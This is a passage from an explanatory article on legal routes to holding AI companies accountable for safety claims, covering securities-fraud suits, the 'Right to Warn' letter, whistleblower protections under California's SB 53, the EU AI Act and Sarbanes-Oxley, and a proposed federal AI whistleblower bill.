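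Securities law does not require a company to reveal everything it knows. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that under the main antifraud rule, investors can sue over half-truths but not over pure silence. A laboratory can therefore reduce its legal risk by saying less about safety, although critics want it to say more. This gives disclosure laws such as SB 53 an additional purpose, because a company that must publish a risk assessment can't avoid liability by staying silent.

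Shareholders' lawsuits also protect only shareholders. A misleading assurance could endanger the public for years without affecting the share price. Investors usually cannot demand internal documents until a judge has decided that their complaint is strong enough to proceed, so they first need evidence from elsewhere, often from an employee.

### Employees who disclose risks

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers that worried them were not illegal. OpenAI had also been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice in May, after Vox revealed it.

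The letter asked companies to make four commitments. They should not use contracts to ban criticism about risks. They should set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and support a culture of open criticism in which staff still protected trade secrets. If these channels failed, they should not punish employees who told the public, even if those employees disclosed confidential information about risk.

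SB 53 turned part of this into law. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that their company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports and keep anyone who uses it informed about the company's response.

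SB 53's special protection covers many of the people best placed to know whether a company's assurance is true, but not an engineer outside safety work who notices the same problem. It also does not list journalists or private evaluators among the people an employee may tell. The statute therefore does little to reduce the risk taken by the employees who described their fears about unreleased models to Mills in November. It also would not clearly have helped the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October over their contacts with outside safety organisations.

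European law comes closer to meeting the letter's final demand. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. They can protect someone who goes public after official channels fail to act, or immediately if the public is in imminent danger. The person must still be reporting a breach of the law, so the rules may not protect someone who reports a serious danger that the AI Act does not address.

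Anthropic's employees gained some protection when the company listed its shares. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 prohibits listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. If Anthropic misled investors about its safeguards, an engineer who worked on any part of the product could report it. The engineer would have to describe the danger as a deception of shareholders, even when reporting a risk to the public.

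The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in 2025, would protect employees who report AI dangers to federal officials or Congress, even if the company has broken no law. Companies can fairly object that an employee may misread a test or reveal a valuable method, but an official can check the report before anyone acts on it and keep the method secret. Legislators could extend the same protection to conversations with accredited evaluators who had promised confidentiality, so that researchers could talk to METR without risking their jobs.
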